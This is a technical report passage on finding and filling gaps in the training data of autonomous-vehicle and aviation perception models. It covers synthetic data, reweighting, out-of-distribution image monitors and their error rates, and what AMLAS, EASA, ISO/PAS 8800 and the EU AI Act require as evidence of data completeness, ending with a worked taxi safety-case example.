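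Once cars are in service, a developer can also send the model's mistakes back to the annotators, retrain on the corrected data and release the new version. Abbaspour and colleagues call this loop a data flywheel. It can fill gaps that nobody predicted, but only after the model makes a mistake that is detected.

### Simulated scenes and inserted objects

Artificial images can fill either kind of gap. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), describes tools that generate whole scenes, tools that turn day images into night images, and tools that paint new objects into existing photographs. The first two suit missing scenarios, and the third suits missing elements.

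*SynthDrive* (2025) reports modest gains from adding 20% synthetic data to the nuScenes training set. The mean average precision of a 3D detector rose by 2.1%, and the gain for motorcycles, which are scarce in the real data, was 4.0%. In a second experiment, the researchers added 40,026 synthetic A-frame signs and 19,544 warning tripods to their own driving data, and average precision on the rare categories rose by 3.5%.

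The gains can look much larger when the starting point is poor. *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) tests a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, to paint rare traffic signs into real street scenes. For 19 rare kinds of sign, the detector's average precision was 1.23 to 7.40 times what it achieved with real data alone. Cutting out real signs and pasting them into other scenes gave part of the same benefit. The diffusion model's largest lead over the best copy-and-paste method was 0.096, or a factor of 1.53. This implies scores of about 0.28 and 0.18 out of 1, so the detector still did badly in that comparison, even with the better method.

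The test set contains only 84 of the rare signs, with between one and 13 of each kind. The researchers also chose kinds of sign that the diffusion model could already draw, so the result provides little evidence about signs that it can't. A generator can have the same gap as the data it is meant to repair. *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025) notes that diffusion models struggle to produce varied images of objects that were rare in their own training data. Its own approach requires the developer to have a 3D model or separate photographs of the object.

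Even simple edits to training images can introduce errors. The traffic-sign researchers turned off mirror-flipping, a standard way to create extra training images, because their data include three pairs of signs that are mirror images of each other. Flipping one sign in a pair would have produced an image of the other with the wrong label.

The larger problem is that detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a detector may learn to rely on artefacts of the synthetic images. This seems especially dangerous when synthetic images supply a missing element. If every cyclist in the night images is synthetic and everything else is real, the generator's artefacts predict "cyclist" perfectly in training, and the detector may ignore real cyclists, who lack those artefacts. The developer can reduce this risk by using the same generator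 to add pedestrians and parked cars to other night images, so that its artefacts no longer indicate a cyclist.

According to the studies that Hofmeijer and colleagues review, varying the synthetic images often helps more than making them realistic, and adding even a few real images can improve a detector substantially. ASAM, which sets standards for vehicle testing, says in *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies* that the main difficulty is knowing what to vary. For example, an object's contours might matter more than its texture.

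Synthetic images can also mislead when developers use them for testing. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that flag unfamiliar images. The best one missed at most 2% of images with synthetic rain but about 35% of images taken in real rain. The synthetic images had drops on the camera lens, while the real ones showed rain only in the surroundings. *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026), which inserts objects into images to reduce the cost of building data sets, warns that developers should evaluate the resulting models on real data and not use them in safety-critical settings without validation for the specific task.

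### Extra weight for rare cases

If the data contain a few examples of a rare case, the developer can make them count for more. Training then minimises a weighted loss

L = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i and wᵢ is that example's weight. Giving five night cyclists a weight of 100 each has roughly the same effect as copying each of them 100 times.

Reweighting can't fill a true gap. If the data contain no night cyclists, there is no term in the sum to multiply. If there are only five, the model may memorise those five bicycles. Similarly, Uselis and colleagues found that four times as many images of the same pairs did not close the gap on unseen pairs. Reweighting makes more sense when the data contain many varied examples of a rare case but common cases outnumber them.

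### A second sensor

A car can also carry a second sensor that works where the first is weak. Cameras do poorly in low light, while lidar works by day and night. But Abbaspour and colleagues note that lidar performs poorly in fog, heavy rain and heavy snow, and that its measurements can be too sparse to show small objects.

The DriveOSS results suggest that combining sensors does not always help, although ASAM recommends it and says that "redundancy always helps". Yan and colleagues compared two lidar models with versions that also used cameras, measuring how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones for familiar classes. On scenes like those in training, the cameras added 2.11 points to one model's score and 13.46 to the other's. On scenes recorded elsewhere, which also contained unknown objects, the first model gained only 0.25 points and the second lost 2.65. Cameras did not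 consistently help the models find the unknown objects either.

One likely reason is that a model trained on both sensors together has the same gaps in both sets of data. If no cyclist rode past during the night recordings, the lidar data have no night cyclists either. A second sensor should therefore help more if its safety function doesn't depend on the same training data. For example, an emergency brake that reacts to any solid object in the car's path doesn't need to learn what a cyclist looks like, though it will sometimes brake for a harmless object such as a cardboard box.

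### Restricting where the system works

EASA allows a developer to narrow the ODD of a learned component to the conditions in which the model performs as required. For instance, the component might have stricter weather limits than the aircraft system it belongs to. The component must also monitor whether its inputs stay within those limits. EASA wants users to have procedures for responding to the monitor's output and to learn about unsafe conditions early enough to act.

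Some limits are easy to monitor. A clock is enough to exclude night driving, and a map to exclude tunnels. Weather is harder because it can change during a trip, so a car that is not allowed to drive in snow still needs some snow data, as in the earlier London example.

Keser and colleagues tested a restriction in which the system rejects images that look too unfamiliar. They applied models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images mostly from German cities, to driving scenes from India. The models label regions of an image, such as road or car. One model's mean overlap with the correct regions was 43.58% on all the Indian images and 49.38% on the quarter that looked most familiar. The filter tended to remove images that the model handled badly, but rejecting three out of four images raised its score by less than six percentage points.

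### Scores and thresholds

A rain sensor produces a single number, which a monitor can compare with a permitted range. A camera image contains millions of numbers, and each pixel value stays within its normal range whether the image shows a car or a camel. EASA notes that some operating parameters in computer vision need a semantic definition, meaning a description of what the image shows. An image monitor therefore needs a way to measure how closely an image resembles the training data.

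The monitors that Keser and colleagues propose start with a large pretrained network, which turns every training image into a list of several hundred numbers or more, called features. The simplest score compares a new image's features f with the average f̄ of the training features:

c(x) = (f · f̄) / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. The best monitor instead uses a normalising flow, a second network that estimates how densely the training images fill each part of the feature space. An image that lands in a sparsely filled part gets a low score.

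The monitor accepts an image if its score is above a threshold t. Keser and colleagues set t so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images, so it raises a false alarm on the other 5%. At ten images per second, that is an average of one false alarm every two seconds. A higher threshold would catch more unfamiliar images but raise more false alarms. A usable system would have to lower the threshold, which would make it miss more unfamiliar images, or wait for several alarms in a row, which would make it react later.

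Published results are easy to misread because researchers use FPR95 for two opposite errors. Keser and colleagues use it for the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. DriveOSS uses it for the share of familiar points that cause false alarms when the monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar ones.

### New scenes and new objects

A monitor of operating conditions protects only against missing scenarios. If a wheelchair user crosses the road while the road type, rain and daylight are all within permitted ranges, the monitor raises no alarm. Image monitors could in principle detect both kinds of gap, and Keser and colleagues tested them on both.

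The familiar images in their comparison came from Cityscapes. To represent a change in the whole scene, the researchers used versions of those images with synthetic fog or rain. To represent new objects in a familiar scene, they used Lost and Found, a collection of real photographs of road hazards taken in similar conditions, and Cityscapes images with synthetic objects painted in. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each monitor missed.

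| Monitor | Fog | Rain | Real objects | Synthetic objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 99% | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| MaxLogit | 95% | 97% | 60% | 95% |
| GradNorm | 6% | 0% | 43% | 94% |
| Flow on ImageNet features | 35% | 5% | 44% | 53% |
| Flow on Grounding DINO features | 0% | 2% | 16% | 2% |

GradNorm, which analyses gradients inside the driving model, had results that fit the claim that monitors protect better against missing scenarios than against missing elements. It caught nearly all the fog and rain but missed many of the real objects and nearly all the synthetic ones. Energy and MaxLogit, which use only the driving model's output scores, did poorly on almost everything, and MaxLogit, contrary to the claim, did better on real objects than on fog.

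The last two monitors use the same type of network and differ mainly in its training data. Grounding DINO was trained on a broader range of images and text than the ImageNet network, and it missed far fewer of the objects. So better features can remove much of the difference between the two kinds of gap. The Grounding DINO monitor missed 35% of the images of real rain and 36% of images with very light synthetic fog, but 8% or fewer of the real images with heavier changes, such as night, fog and snow. How much the picture changes seems to matter at least as much as whether a scenario or an element is missing.

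The object results may also be too optimistic. The Lost and Found photographs show different streets from Cityscapes, so the monitor may be reacting partly to the place. It may also be reacting to traces left by the tool that painted in the synthetic objects. Photographing the same street with and without the object would show whether the monitor is reacting to the object itself.

An alarm about a whole image doesn't show where the problem is. Other monitors check the individual objects that a detector reports, but they can't flag an object that the detector ignored. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors of this kind. With detectors trained on everyday photographs, the monitors correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects that resembled known ones, as a zebra resembles a horse. With detectors trained on driving images, they correctly identified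 between 3% and 9% of unknown objects. The test pictures were general photographs, so the figures for street scenes could be quite different.

This problem did not show up in an older benchmark, which counted only images with at least one detection. For one driving detector, 59% of the images in one test set had no detections. Montoya and colleagues point out that a developer could lower the detector's confidence threshold to give the monitor more objects to check, though this would also let through more doubtful detections.

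Some monitors avoid the problem by scoring every pixel or lidar point, but false alarms then become the main difficulty. When set to catch 95% of the unknown points in DriveOSS, the best method raised false alarms on 32.66% of the familiar ones. With a threshold set on separate data, its overlap with the unknown objects was only 1.07%, or about 92 false alarms and misses for every point it correctly flagged. The false alarms also replaced correct labels, and the model's average score on familiar classes fell from 40.99% to 22.98%.

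Camera methods had false-alarm rates of 62% to 78% on the validation data of *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), another collection of real road anomalies. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling, because the camera models were trained on data in which the backs of traffic signs have no label, while the test counts them as familiar.

Many false alarms come from outside the road and pavement, where a new object would matter less. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, tested a pixel monitor on the Lost and Found dataset. When they scored only the road and pavement, as is usual, a monitor set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels raised false alarms on 1.81% of the other pixels. When they scored the whole image, including buildings and trees, the figure was 70.49%. A developer could limit the monitor to the road and pavement if another program can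 locate them reliably, but the monitor would then ignore a child running across a front garden until the child reached the pavement.

None of these benchmarks tests a missing combination. Their objects are new, whereas a cyclist at night combines two things already in the training data. A monitor trained on daytime cyclists and empty night streets may well classify the combination as familiar. For combinations of listed conditions, a simple alternative is to store a table of those the data cover and have the car raise an alarm when it encounters one that is missing, such as heavy rain in the dark. This won't work for cyclists at night unless the detector recognises the cyclist.

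### How often the gap occurs

Even if a monitor were equally sensitive to both kinds of gap, its alarms would be more useful for a common gap. Suppose that, of 100,000 cases from the toy case, all 28,000 night cases are missing from the training data. A monitor that misses 8% of the night cases and raises false alarms on 5% of the others would give 25,760 correct alarms and 3,600 false ones, so about 88% of its alarms would be correct.

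Now suppose that only wheelchair users are missing. There are about 100 of them in the 100,000 cases. If the monitor misses 16% of them, it gives 84 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 60 is correct. A person supervising the car would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

Night also lasts for hours, so the monitor can combine hundreds of images before it decides, and missing a few does no harm. A wheelchair user, by contrast, may cross the road in seconds. The claim that run-time detection protects better against missing scenarios than against missing elements is therefore mostly right in practice, but frequency and duration are a large part of the reason. A brief, rare scenario, such as driving through a patch of smoke, has little of this advantage.

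### One gap of each kind

A taxi company's training data might lack tunnels (a missing scenario) and cyclists at night (a missing element). In this example, a recording crew costs €100 an hour, which is an invented figure.

The company can exclude tunnels by changing its maps, without any image monitor. If 20 trips a day need a detour and each detour costs €5, the restriction costs €100 a day. Recording 500 tunnel passes at 12 an hour would take a crew about 42 hours and cost €4,200. Labelling would add €1,800, bringing the total to €6,000, the same as 60 days of detours. The company should therefore exclude tunnels now and, if it expects to operate for more than a few months, start recording. The recordings should include motorcyclists and broken-down cars as well as ordinary traffic.

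To avoid cyclists at night, the company would have to stop all driving on streets at night. It would give up 28% of its cases to avoid the 1.4% that contain a night cyclist, or 20 cases for each one with a cyclist. A monitor is not a good substitute. Even if it missed only 16% of night cyclists, a rate no benchmark has shown, in every 100,000 cases it would miss 224 of the 1,400 with night cyclists and raise almost 5,000 false alarms.

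Recording is the better choice here. On busy cycle routes after dark, a crew might record five clips of cyclists an hour. The company needs perhaps 500 clips for training and another 299 independent clips for testing. If the model detects the cyclists in all 299, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of night cyclists. Recording the roughly 800 clips would take about 160 hours, or 40 evenings of four hours each, and cost €16,000 before labelling. The company should keep its taxis off the road at night until the retrained model passes the test.

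## What must a developer show a certification body?

A developer who has found and filled the gaps in the training data must still convince the certification body of this. Four documents, only one of which is law, give most of the detail on what to show about the data.

| Document | Status | What the developer must show about completeness |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Voluntary method | The data meet written requirements, and those requirements are sufficient |
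| EASA's *Concept Paper*, Issue 2 | Guidance for applicants | The data are complete for the requirements and the ODD, and the test data cover the whole ODD |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | The data set has passed each stage of a lifecycle |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Law | The data are as complete as possible for the intended purpose |

None of the four distinguishes missing scenarios from missing elements in those terms, but a developer can present evidence on each separately under any of them.

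### The data argument in AMLAS

AMLAS gives the developer a template for the argument, drawn as a tree of claims in which each branch ends in a piece of evidence. Paterson and colleagues' top claim in the data argument is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Two claims support it: that the data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible, and that the data meet them.

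The developer supports the claim about requirements with a justification report, which may need expert review and statistical analysis. The claim about the data splits into four subclaims, covering relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and the developer supports each with validation results. When validating the data, the developer has to consider how the samples differ from the real environment.

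This structure separates gaps in the requirements from gaps in the data. If the requirements include cyclists at night and the data have none, the completeness claim fails. If the requirements never mention wheelchair users, the completeness claim can still hold, and the fault is in the justification report. But AMLAS has only one completeness claim, so having no night images and having night images without cyclists both count against the same claim.

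The stop-sign example shows why a reviewer should read the justification report as closely as the validation results. The example's table of conditions includes rain and fog but not snow, so a data set without snow could meet the completeness requirement. Yet synthetic snow made the stop-sign component that Sahu and Carlan tested miss about ten times as many signs. The example's images also come from Germany. The developers remove signs that don't exist in Britain, but none of the example's checks cover sign position, which is usually on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain.

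To balance the data, the developers merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class. The merged class has enough examples, but its total doesn't show how many there are of each sign.

### EASA's objectives

EASA wrote its *Concept Paper* to guide applicants until binding rules exist. It sets objectives and, for most of them, describes the evidence that EASA expects to accept. These objectives bear most directly on completeness:

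| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the ODD |
| DA-04 | Set data quality requirements, including completeness and representativeness |
| DA-07 | Have experts review whether the ODD's parameters and ranges are correct and complete |
| DM-07 | Verify the data against the requirements |
| DM-08 | Reassess the ODD and confirm that the test data cover all of it |
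| LM-12 and LM-13 | Test the model's stability across the ODD and its robustness in adverse conditions |
| LM-16 and IMP-12 | Evaluate performance across all pairs of ODD parameters |

The rule about pairs comes closest to detecting a missing element. If time of day and type of road user are both ODD parameters, then a cyclist at night is a pair, and an applicant with no test images of a cyclist at night can't fully meet LM-16. But the rule applies to testing, so it will reveal a gap in the training data only if the model does badly on that pair.

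The wording is also ambiguous. The six features of the stop-sign table form 15 pairs of parameters but 183 pairs of values. An applicant could claim to have covered rain and fog after testing one combination of the two, or after testing all 16. Software testers normally mean all 16, and only that reading guarantees that someone will notice if heavy rain with thick fog is missing. Even data that contain every pair of values could lack a combination of three conditions.

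EASA suggests several methods for checking the data themselves. One is to count the data points in each combination of parameter ranges, much as the German Aerospace Center did in its VerticalCAS study. Counting this way can reveal both kinds of gap if the parameters include the relevant elements.

Another method is principal component analysis, which compresses the data into two or three dimensions so that a person can look for empty areas on a plot. It seems poorly suited to finding a missing scenario, because its axes come from variation in the data. If every image shows daylight, there may be no axis that would reveal the lack of darkness. A third method compares data sets sample by sample, but the training and test data can match perfectly even if both lack night cyclists. EASA accepts that no single check is enough and expects applicants to combine several, usually with extensive expert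 judgement.

Applicants must also provide a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model will do in operation than it did in development. One standard bound on this gap is

G < √[(d log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

where d measures the complexity of the type of model, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With d at one million, ten million examples and δ at 5%, the bound is 0.55, so a model with a 1% error rate in training could have an error rate as high as 56% in operation. A billion examples would bring the bound down to 0.09. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data. Even a tight bound would assume that the training data come from the same distribution as the cases met in operation, so it can't replace evidence of completeness.

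EASA restricts what applicants can use machine learning for, partly because nobody has settled how to meet the hardest objectives. Aviation engineers grade software and hardware items by how serious a failure could be, starting at level A for catastrophic failures. EASA will initially refuse any learned component that contains items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D. In ordinary aircraft design, a developer can sometimes assign an item a lower level because an independent item backs it up, but EASA doesn't allow this inside a learned component.

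### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to meet these objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran it from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million in EU funding, according to EASA slides.

MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. The researchers reviewed over 80 references, selected methods that seemed applicable, and tried them on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks:

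- **Transcribing air traffic control.** A model writes down controllers' spoken instructions. The target is a word error rate of 10% despite noise, fast speech and accents, including French and Chinese ones.
- **Inspecting aircraft.** A model looks for dents and lightning damage in images, with a target accuracy of 95%.
- **Avoiding collisions.** A model reproduces the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones away from other aircraft.

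The collision task is the easiest to check for completeness because its inputs are a few numbers, which an engineer can divide into ranges. Speech is much harder to check. Otherwise thorough recordings could be missing an element such as an accent, but the methods produced no helpful results on the numerical representations of speech.

The results for tables and images were more encouraging, and the researchers dismissed few methods. But most of the methods weren't designed to measure completeness, and none could isolate the effect of even a few of the factors. Each needed expert analysis and was not enough on its own.

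The researchers recommend using both the ODD and the trained model to assess the data. The developer can use the ODD to specify in advance what to collect, then use the model's behaviour to find what to correct. This makes sense because the model's errors can reveal gaps that nobody listed. The developer must still choose the methods and defend the choice. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidance specifies which tools and methods meet EASA's objectives.

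### Must test data cover everything?

AMLAS and EASA differ on the data for the final, independent test. Paterson and colleagues say that verification data don't need to be balanced or complete and will tend to over-represent difficult but realistic cases. EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD.

The main reason to favor hard examples is to make good use of a limited number of tests. Suppose hard cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog, make up 5% of what a car meets, and a tester has room for 1,000 independent images. A random sample would contain about 50 hard cases. If the model gets all 50 right, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than 5.8% of hard cases. With 500 hard images and no failures, that limit drops to 0.6%. Paterson and colleagues also doubt that complete coverage is possible for most real systems. They suggest adding formal verification where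 possible, for example to prove that small changes to an image won't change the model's answer.

EASA, however, needs the test to indicate how the model performs across the ODD. Suppose the model fails on 20% of hard cases and 2% of easy ones. It will fail on 11% of a test set that is half hard and half easy, but on only 2.9% of the cases the car meets if 5% of those are hard. Experts can also be wrong about which cases are hard. A cyclist on a quiet, well-lit street at night looks easy to a person, but may be hard for a model trained without any examples of cyclists at night.

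The tester can resolve most of this conflict by scoring each group of cases separately and weighting its error rate by its share of operation, as Moustafa and colleagues do for subgroups of the ODD. In the example, the weighted error rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%, whatever the mix in the test set. This works if the tester knows the shares and samples fairly within each group, but weighting can't make up for a group with no test images. AMLAS therefore seems right that verification data needn't be balanced, and EASA seems right that they shouldn't leave anything out.

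AMLAS and EASA also divide the data differently. AMLAS has an internal test set as well as the verification set, and its top-level claim about sufficient data applies to both. Developers following AMLAS could use the internal set for broad coverage, but they also use it to choose between candidate models. EASA warns that changing the data or training settings after a test may invalidate the test set, so the internal set probably couldn't serve as EASA's independent test set.

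An applicant could satisfy both by keeping two independent sets, one that covers the ODD and one that concentrates on hard cases. The second would add little work, since EASA already expects tests on edge cases, corner cases and adversarial inputs.

The developer and the certification body would still have to agree on how much coverage is enough. EASA asks for "the necessary level" of completeness, which is open to negotiation. If this means covering every combination, Paterson and colleagues are right to doubt it is possible, but covering every pair is much more realistic.

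### The data set lifecycle for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 organises similar work for cars into a lifecycle. The developer writes requirements for the data set, designs it, collects and labels the data, verifies the result against the requirements, validates it against the intended use, and maintains it afterwards. Alongside these steps, the developer carries out a safety analysis to find faults in the data that could lead to harm, and turns the findings into further requirements.

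Verification and validation can catch different gaps. The 10,000 images from one sunny afternoon in the earlier example would pass verification but should fail validation if the car also drives at night. Maintenance matters because a data set can become incomplete without changing, for instance when a new type of electric scooter appears on the roads.

The specification calls for data that covers both safety-critical scenarios and plausible perturbations. This differs from covering both scenarios and the elements within them, because a perturbation usually alters something already in the picture, for example by adding blur or noise. A data set could therefore cover many perturbations of every scenario and still have no wheelchair users.

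### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose.

A gap is therefore not automatically a breach. Completeness also depends on the system's intended purpose as the provider describes it, so a provider who limits a detector to daylight doesn't need night images. But Article 10 requires providers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. A provider who knows of such a gap and has no plan for it would be in a weak position.

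The Act treats the two kinds of gap slightly differently, though probably not by design. The data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, which fits a missing scenario such as an unfamiliar city. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. This could cover a lack of wheelchair users in the data, if a court accepted that a car's detector is "used on" the pedestrians around it. A missing ladder or sofa would fall under neither provision and would have to come under the general completeness requirement.

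The Act leaves aircraft and cars to their own legislation, so Article 10 doesn't apply to them directly. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 10 applies directly to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, and the assessor can examine the data sets where necessary.

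Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the duties on listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, were to start on 2 August 2026, and those on AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), from the European research project THEMIS 5.0, reports that new rules under the Act apply from 2 December 2026. A developer should therefore take start dates from the amended Act.

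### Aviation rules in late 2026

EASA has begun turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal keeps an initial limit on how critical a learned system can be and rules out safety-related systems that continue to learn in service, according to an EASA statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

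Comments on EASA's proposal closed in March 2026. On 10 September, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*), but in September EASA had still not published it.

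EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the *Concept Paper* in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, to symbolic AI and to advanced automation, which may operate with no person present.

Applicants may eventually get more detailed methods from ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard by the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. EASA expects their work to help complete its list of acceptable evidence. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) base the standard on a "machine learning constituent", which an assessor treats as a single unit made up of one or more models and the data processing they need. EASA (2026) didn't mention the standard when it listed its recent AI work in a September 2026 paper for aviation regulators, so applicants shouldn't assume that following it will be enough.

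The same paper suggests questions authorities could ask applicants, including how the developer selected and labelled the data and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

### A fragment of a safety case

A developer can split the single completeness claim in AMLAS into claims about scenarios and claims about elements. The fragment below does this for the taxi company in the earlier example, which keeps its cars out of tunnels and has recorded extra clips of cyclists at night. The top claim is that the training data are complete enough for the detector to meet its safety requirement within a named version of the ODD. The numbers are invented, except those that follow from the statistics.

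| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario list covers the ODD | An argument tested against counter-hypotheses, and annotators' notes on anything the list doesn't describe | Conditions that nobody has listed or recorded, such as smoke |
| The data contain each listed scenario, or the taxis can't enter it | At least 50 independent drives per scenario, and maps that exclude tunnels | Drives may be too alike, or a map may be out of date |
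| The element list is adequate for each scenario | Hazard analysis, groups of model errors and incident reports | Elements that have not yet caused a recorded error |
| The data contain every viable pair of conditions and elements | A table with at least 30 examples per pair, a reason for each exclusion, and an audit of the labels | Missing combinations of three or more, and whether 30 examples are enough |
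| The detector finds cyclists at night | No misses in 299 independent test clips | It could still miss up to about 1% of them |

The company can use the Good-Turing estimate to roughly quantify some of the uncertainty. Suppose it has 10,000 independent clips from ordinary driving. Four scenarios appear only once, as do 60 pairs of a scenario and a combination of elements. The estimated missing mass is 0.04% for scenarios and 0.56% for elements within covered scenarios.

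This calculation has to exclude the extra clips of night cyclists, because the estimate assumes a natural sample and the company sought those clips out. Excluding them makes the estimate conservative, since extra clips can only reduce what is missing.

A taxi that meets 60 cases an hour will meet a missing combination within a covered scenario about once every three hours, but the detector may handle many of these cases. To estimate how many, the company could choose some rare combinations that it does have, remove each from the training data in turn, retrain the detector and test it on the removed cases. If the detector missed 4% of them on average, the expected rate of misses from missing elements would be 0.56% × 4%, or about one in 4,500 cases. A taxi would have one such miss roughly every 75 hours.

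Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a miss does and whether the emergency brake would catch it. The calculation also assumes that unseen combinations resemble the rare ones the company removed, and the company can't prove this. Still, a reviewer can more easily challenge a stated assumption and a number than a general claim that the data are complete.

### When nobody can inspect the original data

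The fragment covers only the taxi company's own data. If the detector started as a model that another company trained on web images, much of its behaviour may come from data the taxi company has never seen.

In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, developers building a network for a car start from one previously used in an autonomous truck. They record in the development log that it is a good starting point because the truck and the car meet similar driving scenes. This reasoning justifies reusing the network to save time, but it doesn't show what the truck's data contained, so the car's own training data must still meet the completeness requirement.

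If an applicant retrains a model for a new task, EASA applies its data objectives to the new training, validation and test data, and requires the applicant to analyse whether the original model suits its new role. If the applicant uses an off-the-shelf model unchanged, the data objectives apply only to a test set. For several objectives about training, the applicant can rely on the supplier's documentation. If that documentation is inadequate, the applicant must meet those objectives another way, which may be impossible without the original data.

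EASA also requires developers to compare the original model's ODD with the new model's. This is reasonable for a model moved from one airport to another, but a model trained on web images may have no ODD to compare. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but that summary is unlikely to show whether the images include cyclists at night.

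The safest approach is for the developer to claim no credit for the original pretraining data, treat the pretrained model as a starting point, and show that its own data are complete. This gives up one of the main benefits of pretraining, that the model may already handle cases missing from the developer's data.

A developer who wants credit for that ability has to demonstrate it by testing. The taxi company could test the pretrained detector on 299 independent clips of cyclists at night before recording any training clips. If the detector missed none, the company would have the same statistical evidence as for a detector trained on its own recordings. But the company can only test for gaps it knows about, so this method can't support a claim about combinations that nobody has listed.

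The test clips must also be new. If the company took them from a public data set, the original model might have been trained on them, and the result would be misleadingly good. The company can avoid this by recording its own clips after the supplier has finished training the model. If the supplier later releases a new version, the company has to repeat the test, because the evidence applies only to the version it tested.
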